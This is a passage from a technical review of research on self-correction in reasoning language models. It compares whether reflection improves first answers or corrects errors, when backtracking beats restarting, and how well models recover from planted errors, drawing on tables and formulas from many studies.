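| 75% | 25.6 | 5.0% | 44.4 | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6 | 5.3% | 44.1 | 3.6% |

Neither accuracy nor the correction rate shows a trend. The problems and the teacher were the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that seeing more corrections is not enough to teach a student to correct its answers.

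It is weaker evidence about texts assembled from wrong and correct solutions. Qwen3-8B produced the corrective solutions naturally, and a long solution counted as corrective if it had even one correction anywhere. Nobody chose the mistakes or checked that the reflections explained them. In LEMMA, every text contains a correction, within about 600 tokens on average. The set with no corrective solutions may also have contained many repairs made before the first answer.

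Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reinforcement learning. Training raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score by 7.7 points through better first answers and by 0.1 points through reflection. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points from better first answers and 0.3 points from reflection.

These splits slightly understate any improvement in correction. Let *q* be the net share of wrong first answers that reflection corrects, so that

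$$C - S = q\,(1 - A_{\text{first}}).$$

If first answers improve from 60% to 70% correct and *q* stays at 10%, the contribution of reflection falls from 4 points to 3, because the model corrects the same share of wrong answers but has fewer to correct. So if the contribution stays level while first answers improve, *q* must have risen a little. This effect does not apply to the second training experiment, which measured the correction rate among wrong answers directly.

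### Repairs before the first answer

The bigger gap in the evidence is that it misses corrections made before the first answer. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B wrote about 10,700 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,700 after it. If the model writes "the two changes cancel", notices the mistake, and then gives 100 as its first answer, the split counts this as a correct first answer with no correction. But LEMMA trains for exactly this kind of correction, since it cuts off the wrong path before its answer. Reflective Recovery also trains on continuations from the middle of an attempt.

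Such repairs seem to be common. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) sampled 6,000 solutions to AIME problems from Qwen3-8B. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored each line for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. With a moderate score threshold for counting a line as a backtrack, 93–96% of the correct solutions contained at least one. On AIME 2024, the first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words, or very roughly 3,300 tokens, long before the first answer usually appeared.

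Backtracking was even more common in wrong solutions, at over 99%, and it continued for longer. In the last 5% of solutions to AIME 2024 problems, a line was about five times as likely to be a backtrack in a wrong solution as in a correct one. Early backtracking is normal in successful solutions, but these figures don't show that it caused their success.

In *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence that models repair errors better early on. They inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to tell it that it had made an error near the beginning. The model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time during its first solution, but less than 5% of the time in later ones. It usually changed the wording but carried on from the same error, and in 31.1% of cases it made no correction at all. The later prompts came further from the original error,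 though, which may have made it harder to correct.

Better first answers could therefore come from better repairs earlier in the solution. One result from Kang and colleagues is mild evidence against this. Repairs take up space, so a student that made more of them should write more before its first answer, but the students in the cutting experiment did not. Counting the repairs before the first answer in each student's solutions would be a better test.

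### Do changes of mind go with correct answers?

Studies that look at whole solutions get conflicting results, partly because they count different things. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that changes of mind usually go with wrong answers, and *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) reports the same of more reviewing of earlier steps. But *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-correction goes with correct answers. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure based on keywords.

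| Study | What counts as reflection | Includes repairs before the first answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Text between two candidate answers | No |
| Jiang and colleagues, main comparison | Whole solutions after the first | No |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | A change to a different strategy | Yes, if the method changes |
| Nyandwi and colleagues | Any revision of an earlier step | Yes |
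| Feng and colleagues | Text that checks, repeats or withdraws earlier work | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Keywords such as "wait" | Yes, even if nothing changes |

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with reinforcement learning and collected over a million of their solutions at different stages of training. The tasks were mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They filtered for words like "wait" and then had GPT-4o judge whether each solution contained a change of strategy, and 6.31% did. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, 2.57% of solutions with a change were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without.

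That gap mostly reflects the mix of tasks. Over four-fifths of the smallest model's changes of strategy came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved anyway, so it is fairer to look at each task separately.

| Model and task | Correct without a change | Correct with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, mathematics | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, mathematics | 66.1% | 28.2% |
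| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, mathematics | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, crosswords | 9.6% | 20.1% |

Models also change strategy more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared solutions to the same problem, the smallest model's gap in mathematics shrank from 18 points to 8, and its advantage in crosswords from 10.5 points to 3.3, which could be due to chance. Changing strategy did not become more helpful as training went on.

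A model is more likely to change strategy when an attempt is already going badly, so even the remaining 8 points don't show that the change does harm.

Nyandwi and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge 15,282 solutions by 15 models. Among the text-only models, accuracy was 12.4 points higher when a solution contained a self-correction. They then compared eight solutions for each of 250 problems from MATH-500. Accuracy was 27 points higher with self-correction for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, and 8 points higher for a version without reasoning training. Expressing doubt made almost no difference to the reasoning version's accuracy.

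However, the judge had the correct answer. It may have been more likely to call a revision a correction when the solution ended correctly, which would exaggerate the benefit.

Both results could still be right. Correcting an algebra slip may well be associated with right answers, and abandoning a whole approach with wrong ones. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 16 solutions to each problem from ten models. For most models, solutions with a larger share of reviewing were less likely to be correct, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics. A larger share of steps in abandoned branches predicted wrong answers more consistently, and did so for every model.

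They also tested for a causal effect by deleting the abandoned branches from unsuccessful solutions, and accuracy rose substantially. A wrong path apparently continues to influence a model after the model abandons it, which is a disadvantage of reflective chains of thought compared with direct solutions.

### Are later solutions worse than the first?

Jiang and colleagues claim that the solutions a model writes after its first one do more harm than good. They excluded cases where the first and later solutions were both correct. In the remaining cases on AIME 2025, later solutions corrected a wrong answer 4.3–7.1% of the time, depending on the model, and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 13.0–18.8% of the time.

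Their explanation is that errors lead to further errors. They had a language model link each error in a solution to the earlier error most likely to have caused it, which produced a set of trees, or "forest", for each solution. In the price problem, "the two changes cancel" would be the root of a tree, and "so the original price was 96" would branch from it. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions contained 6.9 trees on average, and its later solutions contained 8.1. The trees in later solutions were also larger, with an average of 8.4 errors each instead of 7.1.

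Correcting a root error early had the largest effect, reducing the final size of the error tree by 58%. When the researchers corrected only a later error, the uncorrected error that caused it led to a new one within 15 steps in 84% of cases. This supports LEMMA's choice to correct the first wrong step rather than the errors that follow from it.

The claim that later solutions do net harm is less convincing. Kang and colleagues found that all eight of their models, including Qwen3-8B, which both groups tested, scored higher on AIME 2025 with their final answers than with their first. If the changes that Jiang and colleagues report applied to final answers, later solutions would have lowered Qwen3-8B's score by about 4 points. But when they stopped the model as soon as its answer had stabilised, its score rose only from 61.1 to 61.3, while its token use fell by 45%. Later solutions seem mostly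 to have wasted text rather than caused errors.

The token limit may explain some of the difference. Jiang and colleagues list a limit of 16,000 tokens per solution, and in the other study Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME 2025 averaged about that length. A solution that hits the limit during a second attempt may lose a correct first answer.

A test of stability is also hard to interpret. The researchers cut correct solutions at various points and had Qwen3-8B finish each one 100 times. The model went wrong 0.7% of the time when continuing a first solution and 18.2% of the time when continuing a later one. But the two groups contain different problems, and those with a correct later solution may have been harder.

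Their method for improving the first solution raised accuracy more than stopping early. When the model seems uncertain about the next token, a program works out how it would continue after a phrase such as "No, I made a mistake", and makes those continuations less likely:

$$\log \hat{P}(x_t \mid h) = \log P(x_t \mid h) - \alpha \log P(x_t \mid h, n).$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, *h* is the problem and the text so far, *n* is the inserted phrase and α sets the strength of the effect. On AIME 2024, this method raised Qwen3-8B's score from 70.0 to 73.8 by itself and to 75.6 with early stopping. Both groups therefore found that improving the first solution helped more than adding text after it.

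### Can training improve correction itself?

A model can correct its answer when something outside it prompts it to. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model for a second solution after adding "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, as it corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 correct ones wrong. Sampling again should not by itself raise average accuracy, so the second pass did help. But without a neutral prompt for comparison, we can't tell whether the expression of doubt mattered. When Kumar and colleagues asked an untrained Gemini model to reconsider, its accuracy fell by 11 points.

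Wang and colleagues tried to train better reflection directly. They measure it by the Effective Reflection Ratio,

$$\text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_i a_i R_i}{\sum_i R_i},$$

where $R_i$ is the number of reflection keywords in solution *i*, and $a_i$ is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if not. The ratio is simply the share of keywords that occur in correct solutions. Ten needless checks of a correct answer count as ten effective reflections. A real correction counts for nothing if the solution later goes wrong for another reason.

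The ratio also tends to rise when accuracy does. If correct and wrong solutions contained equally many keywords on average, the ratio would equal the accuracy. For a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the ratio was 0.26 and accuracy was 55.6%, so wrong solutions contained about 3.6 times as many keywords as correct ones. After the full training, the ratio was 0.50 and accuracy was 63.1%, so wrong solutions still contained about 1.7 times as many. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't fully explain the higher ratio, but wrong solutions may simply have become shorter.

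The training has two stages. In the first, the model solves problems and writes a critique of each solution, and a program keeps the critiques that reach the correct answer. The model then trains on these critiques with the original solution in the prompt, which in effect masks the solution's mistakes from the training loss. The second stage is reinforcement learning that rewards both correct answers and good reflections. GPT-4o scores the reflections from 0 to 10 and gives at most 2 points to one that finds fault with a correct step or approves a wrong one.

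The table gives average scores on four tests of mathematics and science. The control used the same number of the model's own correct solutions.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| Own correct solutions | 41.7 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| Own critiques | 42.5 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| Own critiques, then reinforcement learning | – | 65.1 | – |

Training on critiques beat the control at every model size, though by less than a point for the smallest model. But these are scores for solving problems directly, and Wang and colleagues did not separate first answers from later corrections. As in the second experiment by Kang and colleagues, the proportion of critiques that corrected a mistake hardly mattered. With 1,000 such critiques and 0 to 3,000 that confirmed a correct solution, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged between 60.2 and 61.7, with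 no clear trend.

It is also unclear how much the reward for good reflections added. The 7-billion-parameter experiment has no version that rewards only correct answers. In a test on another small model, scores on AIME 2024 levelled off at 42–44% with either reward alone and peaked near 49% with both. However, the main results give that model a score of only 44.2 after training with both rewards.

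Wang and colleagues measured correction directly in one test, using another model's solutions to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The other model had solved 23.3% of them. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model lowered that score to 20.0% when it criticised and revised the solutions. It raised the score to 33.3% after training on critiques and to 50.0% after reinforcement learning. The number of wrong answers it corrected rose from one to four and then nine, while the number of correct answers it made wrong fell from two to one.

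This is the clearest sign that training can improve correction, but it doesn't show that the model learned to find mistakes. It could have corrected the answers by solving the problems from scratch. After the full training, it scored 63.1% on the same problems when it worked alone, so it would have done better to ignore the solutions it was given.

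## When does going back to fix an error beat starting again?

Going back to fix an error is better than starting again when the solver can tell where the reasoning first went wrong, because the steps before that point are still usable. When it can't, independent attempts are often at least as good, if there is a way to pick out the correct one. The support for this comes from mathematics and from experiments, mostly with small models on puzzles.

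### An illustration with fifty steps

Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the solver gets each one right with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. An attempt with no errors has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0052, so getting one takes about 194 attempts on average. Now suppose the solver always finds its first error, keeps the steps before it and tries again from there. Each step fails 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11 times on average before it succeeds, so the whole solution needs about 5.6 repairs on average.

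How much text this saves depends on when the solver notices the error.

| Solver | Steps written, on average |
|---|---|
| Finishes each attempt, then starts again | 9,700 |
| Stops at the first error, then starts again | 1,930 |
| Finishes each attempt, then redoes it from the first error | 192 |
| Stops at the first error and redoes that step | 56 |

Stopping early cuts the text to a fifth of its length if the solver still starts over each time. Keeping the correct steps cuts it to a fiftieth, even if the solver looks for the error only at the end.

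The solver doesn't have to be very good at finding errors. If it finds the first error half the time and otherwise picks a later step, it needs about 11 repairs. If it finds the first error only a tenth of the time, it needs about 56, still far fewer than 194. But if it always picks a later step, it never succeeds, because the first error stays in the text.

Real solvers differ from this simplified illustration in important ways. Someone who thinks a 20% cut and a 20% rise cancel will probably make the same mistake on the second try. Going back to fix an error and starting again also both require a way to tell that an answer is wrong.

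### Reflection as an update on what to try next

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, developed a theory that allows for stubborn mistakes. A model makes one attempt after another and keeps them all in the text it reads. After each failure, a reflection blames one step, and the model becomes less likely to take that step from the same point. The score of a step *a* after a partial solution *h* becomes

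$$\ell(a \mid h) = \ell_0(a \mid h) - \eta\, n(h,a),$$

where $\ell_0$ is the original score (the logarithm of the step's probability, up to a constant), *n* is the number of times that reflections have blamed the step at that point, and η is the strength of the update. Each reflection therefore multiplies the step's relative weight by $e^{-\eta}$. In statistical terms, the model's original probabilities are a prior belief about which reasoning is correct, and the reflections are evidence that updates it.

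Suppose that in the price problem, after "Let the original price be P", the model gives "The two changes cancel" a probability of 60% and a correct step 40%. With η = 0.5, one reflection that identifies the wrong step as the error lowers its probability to 48%, and four lower it to 17%. If the reflections instead identify the next line, "So the final price equals P", as the error, the probability of "The two changes cancel" stays at 60%, and the model only tries other ways to continue from that false claim.

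The main theorem has three conditions:

- From any correct partial solution, the model gives correct next steps a total probability of at least γ.
- Once the same first error has appeared in *m* failed attempts, the reflection blames it with probability at least *p*.
- The model never resumes from a partial solution that a reflection has already rejected.

For a problem with one correct solution of at most *n* steps and at most *W* options at each step, the model then finds the solution with probability at least 1 − δ within

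$$T = \tilde{O}\!\left(nWm + \frac{nW}{p\,\eta}\log\frac{1}{\gamma} + \frac{1}{p^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

attempts, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and smaller logarithmic factors. This grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially. Blaming the first wrong step counts against every solution that begins in the same way, and there are at most *nW* possible first errors. Once the reflections have blamed each of them often enough, the correct solution is almost all that remains.

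Unlikely steps also take much less computation. If the correct next step has a probability γ of one in a thousand, independent sampling needs about a thousand tries to hit it, but log(1/γ) is only 6.9.

However, the theorem describes how the number of attempts grows with the number of steps, and it guarantees little for short problems. With two options per step, perfect reflections and η = 0.5, the explicit bound in the proof is about 5,900 attempts for an even chance of solving the 50-step example, while 134 independent attempts are enough. With 200 steps, the bound is about 28,000 attempts, compared with about a billion independent attempts.

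### When the reflection comes too late

If the reflections locate only late errors, the advantage disappears. Wolf and colleagues consider reflections that identify errors only in the second half of an $n$-step attempt until they have ruled out every wrong step there. If each wrong partial solution in the first half has at least two continuations, the chance of taking a correct first step doesn't improve during the first $2^{n/2}$ failed attempts. For 50 steps, that is about 34 million attempts.

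A short delay in flagging an error is tolerable. If the reflection flags a step at most Δ steps after the first error, then under some further assumptions the main term of the bound grows by a factor of $1 + W + \dots + W^{\Delta}$, where $W$ is the number of options per step. With three options per step and a delay of two steps, the factor is 13. Flagging a correct step by mistake is also tolerable, as long as this happens only a limited number of times for each correct step.

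Approving a wrong step reduces the chance of success, because the model becomes more likely to take it again. Wolf and colleagues conclude that ruling out wrong reasoning is more robust than reinforcing correct reasoning. That may be true, but their proof doesn't establish it, since marking a correct step as wrong also does harm. They show that a search can still succeed when a limited number of correct steps are marked wrong, but they don't analyse whether it could succeed when a similar number of wrong steps are approved. Still, the harm from approving wrong steps is a reason for concern about ASTRO's texts, which train the student to write "It seems correct so far" after most steps.

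### Can a model learn this from text?

Wolf and colleagues also prove that ordinary next-token training can teach the search. Suppose that a student trains on transcripts of a search that usually succeeds within *T* attempts. If its average loss per step on such transcripts is at most

$$\frac{\delta\varepsilon^2}{4T},$$

then on a new problem, with probability at least 1 − δ, it succeeds within *T* attempts at least 1 − ε of the time. The number of transcripts it needs grows roughly as $n^2W^2$, which is polynomial rather than exponential.

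For δ = ε = 0.1 and *T* = 100, the required loss is 0.0000025, while a single token with probability 0.9 adds 0.11. No student could reach this loss on transcripts with much randomness, because even a perfect copy of the search would have a higher loss. However, the argument also works if only the excess over the lowest possible loss is this small, which is more realistic but still demanding.

The learnability result applies to transcripts of a search that already finds its early errors. A student model trained on reflections that place the error at the wrong step could learn an inefficient search just as well.

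Another theorem concerns reinforcement learning. If each blamed step is wrong with probability *p* > 1/2, the best way to add one more attempt is to apply the same update with η = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For *p* = 0.9, one reflection divides the step's relative weight by 9. This update is essentially Bayes' rule. Wolf and colleagues say the theorem does not fully describe how reinforcement learning works, but it suggests why training that rewards correct answers might favour this kind of search.

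### What the tests on real models show

Wolf and colleagues tested whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could locate early errors by giving it chains of arithmetic and solved equations, each with one inserted error. The model often named the exact step that contained the error, and sometimes named a later one. But the researchers had prompted it to look for an error, and each step was a calculation it could check separately. Mistaken assumptions in a model's own reasoning are probably harder to find.

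They then took solutions to AIME 2025 problems by two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They cut each solution about every 1,000 tokens and had the model give a final answer 100 times from each cut. In successful solutions, the share of correct answers generally rose towards 100%, with some drops along the way. In unsuccessful ones, it stayed low and erratic. Most passages between one "Wait" and the next changed the share very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot.

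These patterns are consistent with the theory but are only a weak test of it, because a solution that ends correctly will almost always have a high share near the end, however the model got there. Wolf and colleagues did not measure how often the models' reflections on these problems blamed the first error, the quantity that matters most in the theorem.

They did find that models often violate the condition of not returning to rejected work. The table gives the percentage of failed solutions in which the model repeatedly resumed from a partial solution it had rejected.

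| Distilled R1 model | Most probable token each time | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

Larger models did this less, but even the largest did it in over a quarter of its failures. The exponential gain is therefore an ideal case that these models don't reach reliably.

### Two games at equal cost

To show that backtracking is worthwhile, an experiment has to compare it with starting again. The theorem by Wei and Kim, described earlier, doesn't make this comparison, because their models can leave a dead end only by walking back. If the model trained on clean paths could return directly to the start, the exponential gap would disappear. The model picks one of *W* branches at random and then moves straight ahead, so it would reach the target in about *W* attempts. In the example of three branches with three diamonds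 each, that is about three attempts of eight moves each.

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind journey learning, directly compared going back to fix an error with starting again. They trained small models from scratch on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. For each game, one model trained on complete depth-first searches, including the dead ends, and another trained on direct solutions taken from the same searches.

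At test time, the search model wrote one long text of up to 4,096 tokens, while the direct model made many independent attempts. The researchers matched the two by the number of arithmetic operations, not by tokens. This matters because a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the cost of a text grows faster than its length. For *N* texts of *T* tokens each, the cost is

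$$N L \left(cT + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right),$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is their width and *c* is the fixed cost per token in each layer. For the Countdown model, one text of 4,096 tokens costs about as much as 23 texts of 256 tokens, although it is only 16 times as long as one of them.

| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main models | 17 million parameters | 38 million parameters |
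| Training problems, search model | 500,000 | 2.8 million |
| Training problems, direct model | 285,000 | 2.8 million |
| Problems solved by the searches in the data | 57% | 98% |
| Depth of the search | 3 moves | 50–60 cells |
| Better at equal cost | Direct solutions, many attempts | Search |

On Countdown, the search model solved 102 of 200 new problems at its full length, almost the same rate as in *Stream of Search*. In that paper, the search model easily beat the direct model, but the direct model had only one attempt. With equal computation, the direct model did better at every budget. On Sudoku, the search model did better.

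The result for Countdown depends on having a checker. The direct model got credit if any of its attempts was correct, which is reasonable when a program can check an answer instantly. With majority voting, its accuracy was about the same as with a single attempt, partly because many Countdown problems have several correct solutions.

### Two faults in the search texts

Qin and colleagues found that the search model copied the program's way of searching, including its inefficiency. It tended to visit many wrong endings on the Countdown problems where the program had done so. The direct model needed at most ten attempts for most of the problems it could solve. Increasing the search model's size from 3 to 144 million parameters did not improve it on Countdown, because it already solved close to the 57% of problems that the program could solve. Training it on a mixture of 32 search strategies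 helped, but not enough to beat the direct model.

The other fault was that the texts spelled out every step, so training did not push the model to do any of the work without writing it down. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from the searches, the model solved 124 of the 200 problems instead of 102, roughly matching the direct model, but it failed on 19 that the original search model had solved.

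Reinforcement learning on the same training problems then raised the Countdown search model's accuracy to nearly 70%, well above that of the program it had learned from, and its mistakes no longer followed the program's pattern. The direct model's accuracy on a single attempt rose to just over 40%, but its attempts became so similar that extra ones hardly helped. Training on searches may therefore be more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning than by itself. But the improved search model only reached about the accuracy that the direct model had achieved with multiple attempts before reinforcement learning.

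### Why Sudoku might favour going back

Qin and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes mainly to depth. A new attempt at Countdown repeats at most three moves, while one at a hard Sudoku repeats dozens. To test this, they joined two Countdown problems into one, and the direct model's lead shrank or reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku, the search model's lead shrank for the 38-million-parameter models, but the results for the smaller ones were unclear. Depth evidently matters, but the quality of the training searches probably does too, since those searches solved nearly every Sudoku but only 57% of the Countdown problems.

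A related study, *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), varied the number of backtracks in the training texts used before reinforcement learning. One backtrack worked best for Countdown. For Sudoku, five backtracks raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score from 11.8% to 32.1%. On an easier pattern puzzle, backtracking generally lowered performance.

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of depth with a maze-like graph. At each junction, the model has to choose between a short route, a long route and a dead end, which look alike at first. They trained small models on either shortest paths or depth-first searches, using the same number of tokens for each. On the graph with the most junctions, the model trained on searches always found a valid route, while the one trained on shortest paths never did. A random walk that can't go back has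 a 1 in 768 chance of taking the shortest path through that graph, and the number of short attempts needed to match one long search grows exponentially with the number of junctions. For any fixed total number of tokens, longer searches did better than a larger number of short ones. However, the dead ends in this graph are unmistakable once reached, which makes it the ideal case for going back.

### Larger models tend to repeat themselves

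*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and distilled R1 models on AIME 2025 and programming problems. A model either solved each problem several times independently or saw its earlier solutions before writing the next. For the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better than sequential ones. Asking the model to find problems in its previous answer worked no better than telling it "Please re-answer", and on AIME it worked worse.

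The models wrote much less reasoning when they could see earlier solutions, so this comparison does not hold compute equal. The shorter reasoning seems to be part of the problem. The later solutions were also more alike than independent ones. On one AIME problem whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B answered 147 in its seventh attempt and repeated almost the same argument in its eighth. Input length alone was not the cause, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before a programming problem did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy.

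In Wolf and colleagues' theory, a failed attempt makes its wrong steps less likely. Here, seeing earlier attempts apparently made the model more likely to repeat them. When Gu and colleagues showed each model the errors from all the tests its program would have to pass, sequential attempts caught up with independent ones for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one. This supports the claim that accurate feedback matters, but even with this feedback, sequential attempts did no better than independent ones. An error message also identifies only the failing input, not the faulty line.

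Other comparisons favour sequential work. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that repeated refinement beat majority voting by 6.6 to 8.9 points on GPQA for a Qwen3 model, with equal budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. On tasks that require many steps in order, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that voting among short answers could not match a chain of thought with the same number of tokens. That result shows the value of writing out steps, whether or not the model goes back to fix errors. The better strategy depends on the task, the model and how the experiment selects among independent attempts.

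### Better-aimed reflections, or more of them?

The theory implies that reflections in training data should identify the step where the reasoning first went wrong. LEMMA comes close by cutting the wrong path at its first error. SkillFactory's reflections end by judging the whole attempt, so the student can learn from them to try again, but not necessarily where to resume. The way ASTRO builds its texts can even stop the solver from going back far enough. If two wrong endings share an early mistake, the solver leaves the first ending, returns to a point after that mistake, and continues to the second.

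*Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) measures this aim by counting a backtrack as perfect if it returns to the last correct step before the first error. The training texts come from the student model's own failed branches, and a program that checks every step chooses where each backtrack should go. The results below are for Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks.

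| Qwen3 model, 4 billion parameters | Backtracks per problem | Perfect backtracks | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 113.9 | 5.2% | 0% |
| Trained on correct solutions only | 0.03 | 2.9% | 29.4% |
| Trained with failed branches | 4.5 | 14.4% | 50.4% |

The untrained model went back more than a hundred times per problem and solved nothing, so frequent backtracking is not enough. That model may also have failed because it had never practised the puzzle or the answer format. The model trained with failed branches had more varied training data than the one trained without them, so better-targeted backtracking can't explain the whole gain.

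*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) also suggests that the total number of backtracks is uninformative. The average per solution barely changed with reinforcement learning, from 24.2 before to 23.9 after, but the average in correct solutions rose from 12.9 to 20.6. The model may have learned to backtrack more productively, or it may have started to solve harder problems, which need more backtracking.

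In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a model fit assembled texts more easily when they returned to a promising earlier step than when they joined an arbitrary wrong solution to a correct one. This comparison covers only training loss, and a text can be easier to predict without being more useful.

Going back to the right step can still fail, because the model then has to find a better continuation. When Beresnev and colleagues trained for three passes over the failed branches in small Sudoku puzzles instead of one, the backtracks became more accurate, but the models trained in repeated rounds of search usually solved fewer puzzles. Leaving a short note about the failed branch in the text helped, probably because it made the model less likely to repeat the mistake. Corrective reflections are rare in ordinary reasoning text, so a developer who collects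 them has good reason to check which step each one identifies as wrong before adding more. None of these experiments changes only the step identified as wrong while keeping the rest of the text fixed, so the benefit of identifying it more accurately is still an inference.

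## Does fine-tuning create the ability to notice errors, or was it there already?

Pretrained models already have some of this ability. They can recover from errors that an experimenter inserts into a chain of thought, and they get better at it as pretraining continues. Fine-tuning can make them recover far more often. Neither kind of training helps nearly as much with errors a model makes itself.

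The answer affects what a reflective chain of thought has to teach. If a model can already tell that "The two changes cancel" is wrong, it only has to learn to stop and act on that. A few thousand examples might then be enough, and a vague reflection like ASTRO's "I'm not sure" might work as well as a precise one. If the model can't tell, it has to learn what errors look like, and a reflection that places the error in the wrong step could do real harm.

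In early tests, models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback often changed right answers to wrong ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) calls this setting intrinsic self-correction. For a more direct test, later researchers planted an error in an unfinished chain of thought and let the model continue.

### Planting errors during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) ran this test on 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints were saved at different points in pretraining, before any fine-tuning on instructions or reasoning.

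For most tasks, a stronger model introduced small errors into a correct solution so that it led to a wrong answer. The researchers then added "Wait," and had the checkpoint continue. On the price problem, the text might be "The changes multiply the price by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.86, so the original price was about 112. Wait,". They made six sets of these texts, covering word problems, programming, logic and trivia.

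A correction counted as explicit if another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged that the continuation acknowledged an error. Any other correct answer counted as an implicit correction, which could include cases where a checkpoint ignored the planted text and solved the problem afresh. Compared with human labels, DeepSeek-V3 was right at least 95% of the time when it reported an acknowledgement, but it missed between 24% and 39% of acknowledgements.

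On the texts made from GSM8K, accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.86 for explicit corrections alone and 0.01 for implicit ones, so the improvement came almost entirely from solutions that acknowledged the error. As early as about 1% of the way through pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model's output included an objection that an answer of 42.6 was not a whole number. Essential AI also reports at least one correction in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, but a single correction is weak evidence when the GSM8K set alone has 9,070 texts.

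The word "Wait," is a hint, so the researchers also tried leaving it out and replacing it with "Wait, I made a mistake". The three accuracies fitted a simple formula:

$$A_{\text{wait}} = e\,A_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,A_{\text{none}}.$$

Here *e* is the share of continuations that acknowledge an error after "Wait,", $A_{\text{told}}$ is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and $A_{\text{none}}$ is the accuracy from implicit correction with no hint. If *e* is 0.4 and the other two are 0.6 and 0.2, the accuracy after "Wait," is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. A checkpoint that acknowledged the error did about as well as one that had been told about it. The checkpoints' accuracy was limited by how seldom they acknowledged errors, which reflective texts could plausibly change.

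But every text in the test contained an error, so a checkpoint that expressed doubt about everything would also have scored well. These scores therefore don't measure how well the models tell wrong steps from right ones.

### Recovery without a hint

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave the models no hint. Each of seven finished models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then altered this opening, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the original model completed the solution as if it had written every word. In a second version, all seven models continued from altered openings by another model. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. Only QwQ and R1 are reasoning models.

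| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The small models nearly always carried the error through to the end. The two models with roughly 70 billion parameters recovered in over 40% of cases without any reasoning training, so such training is not strictly necessary for recovery. R1 did far better, but it is also much larger.

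QwQ's results suggest that its ability to notice errors depends on the style of the opening it is given. It recovered from most errors in its own openings but from few in another model's. Silver and colleagues observed that it often failed to start its usual self-questioning when the style was unfamiliar.

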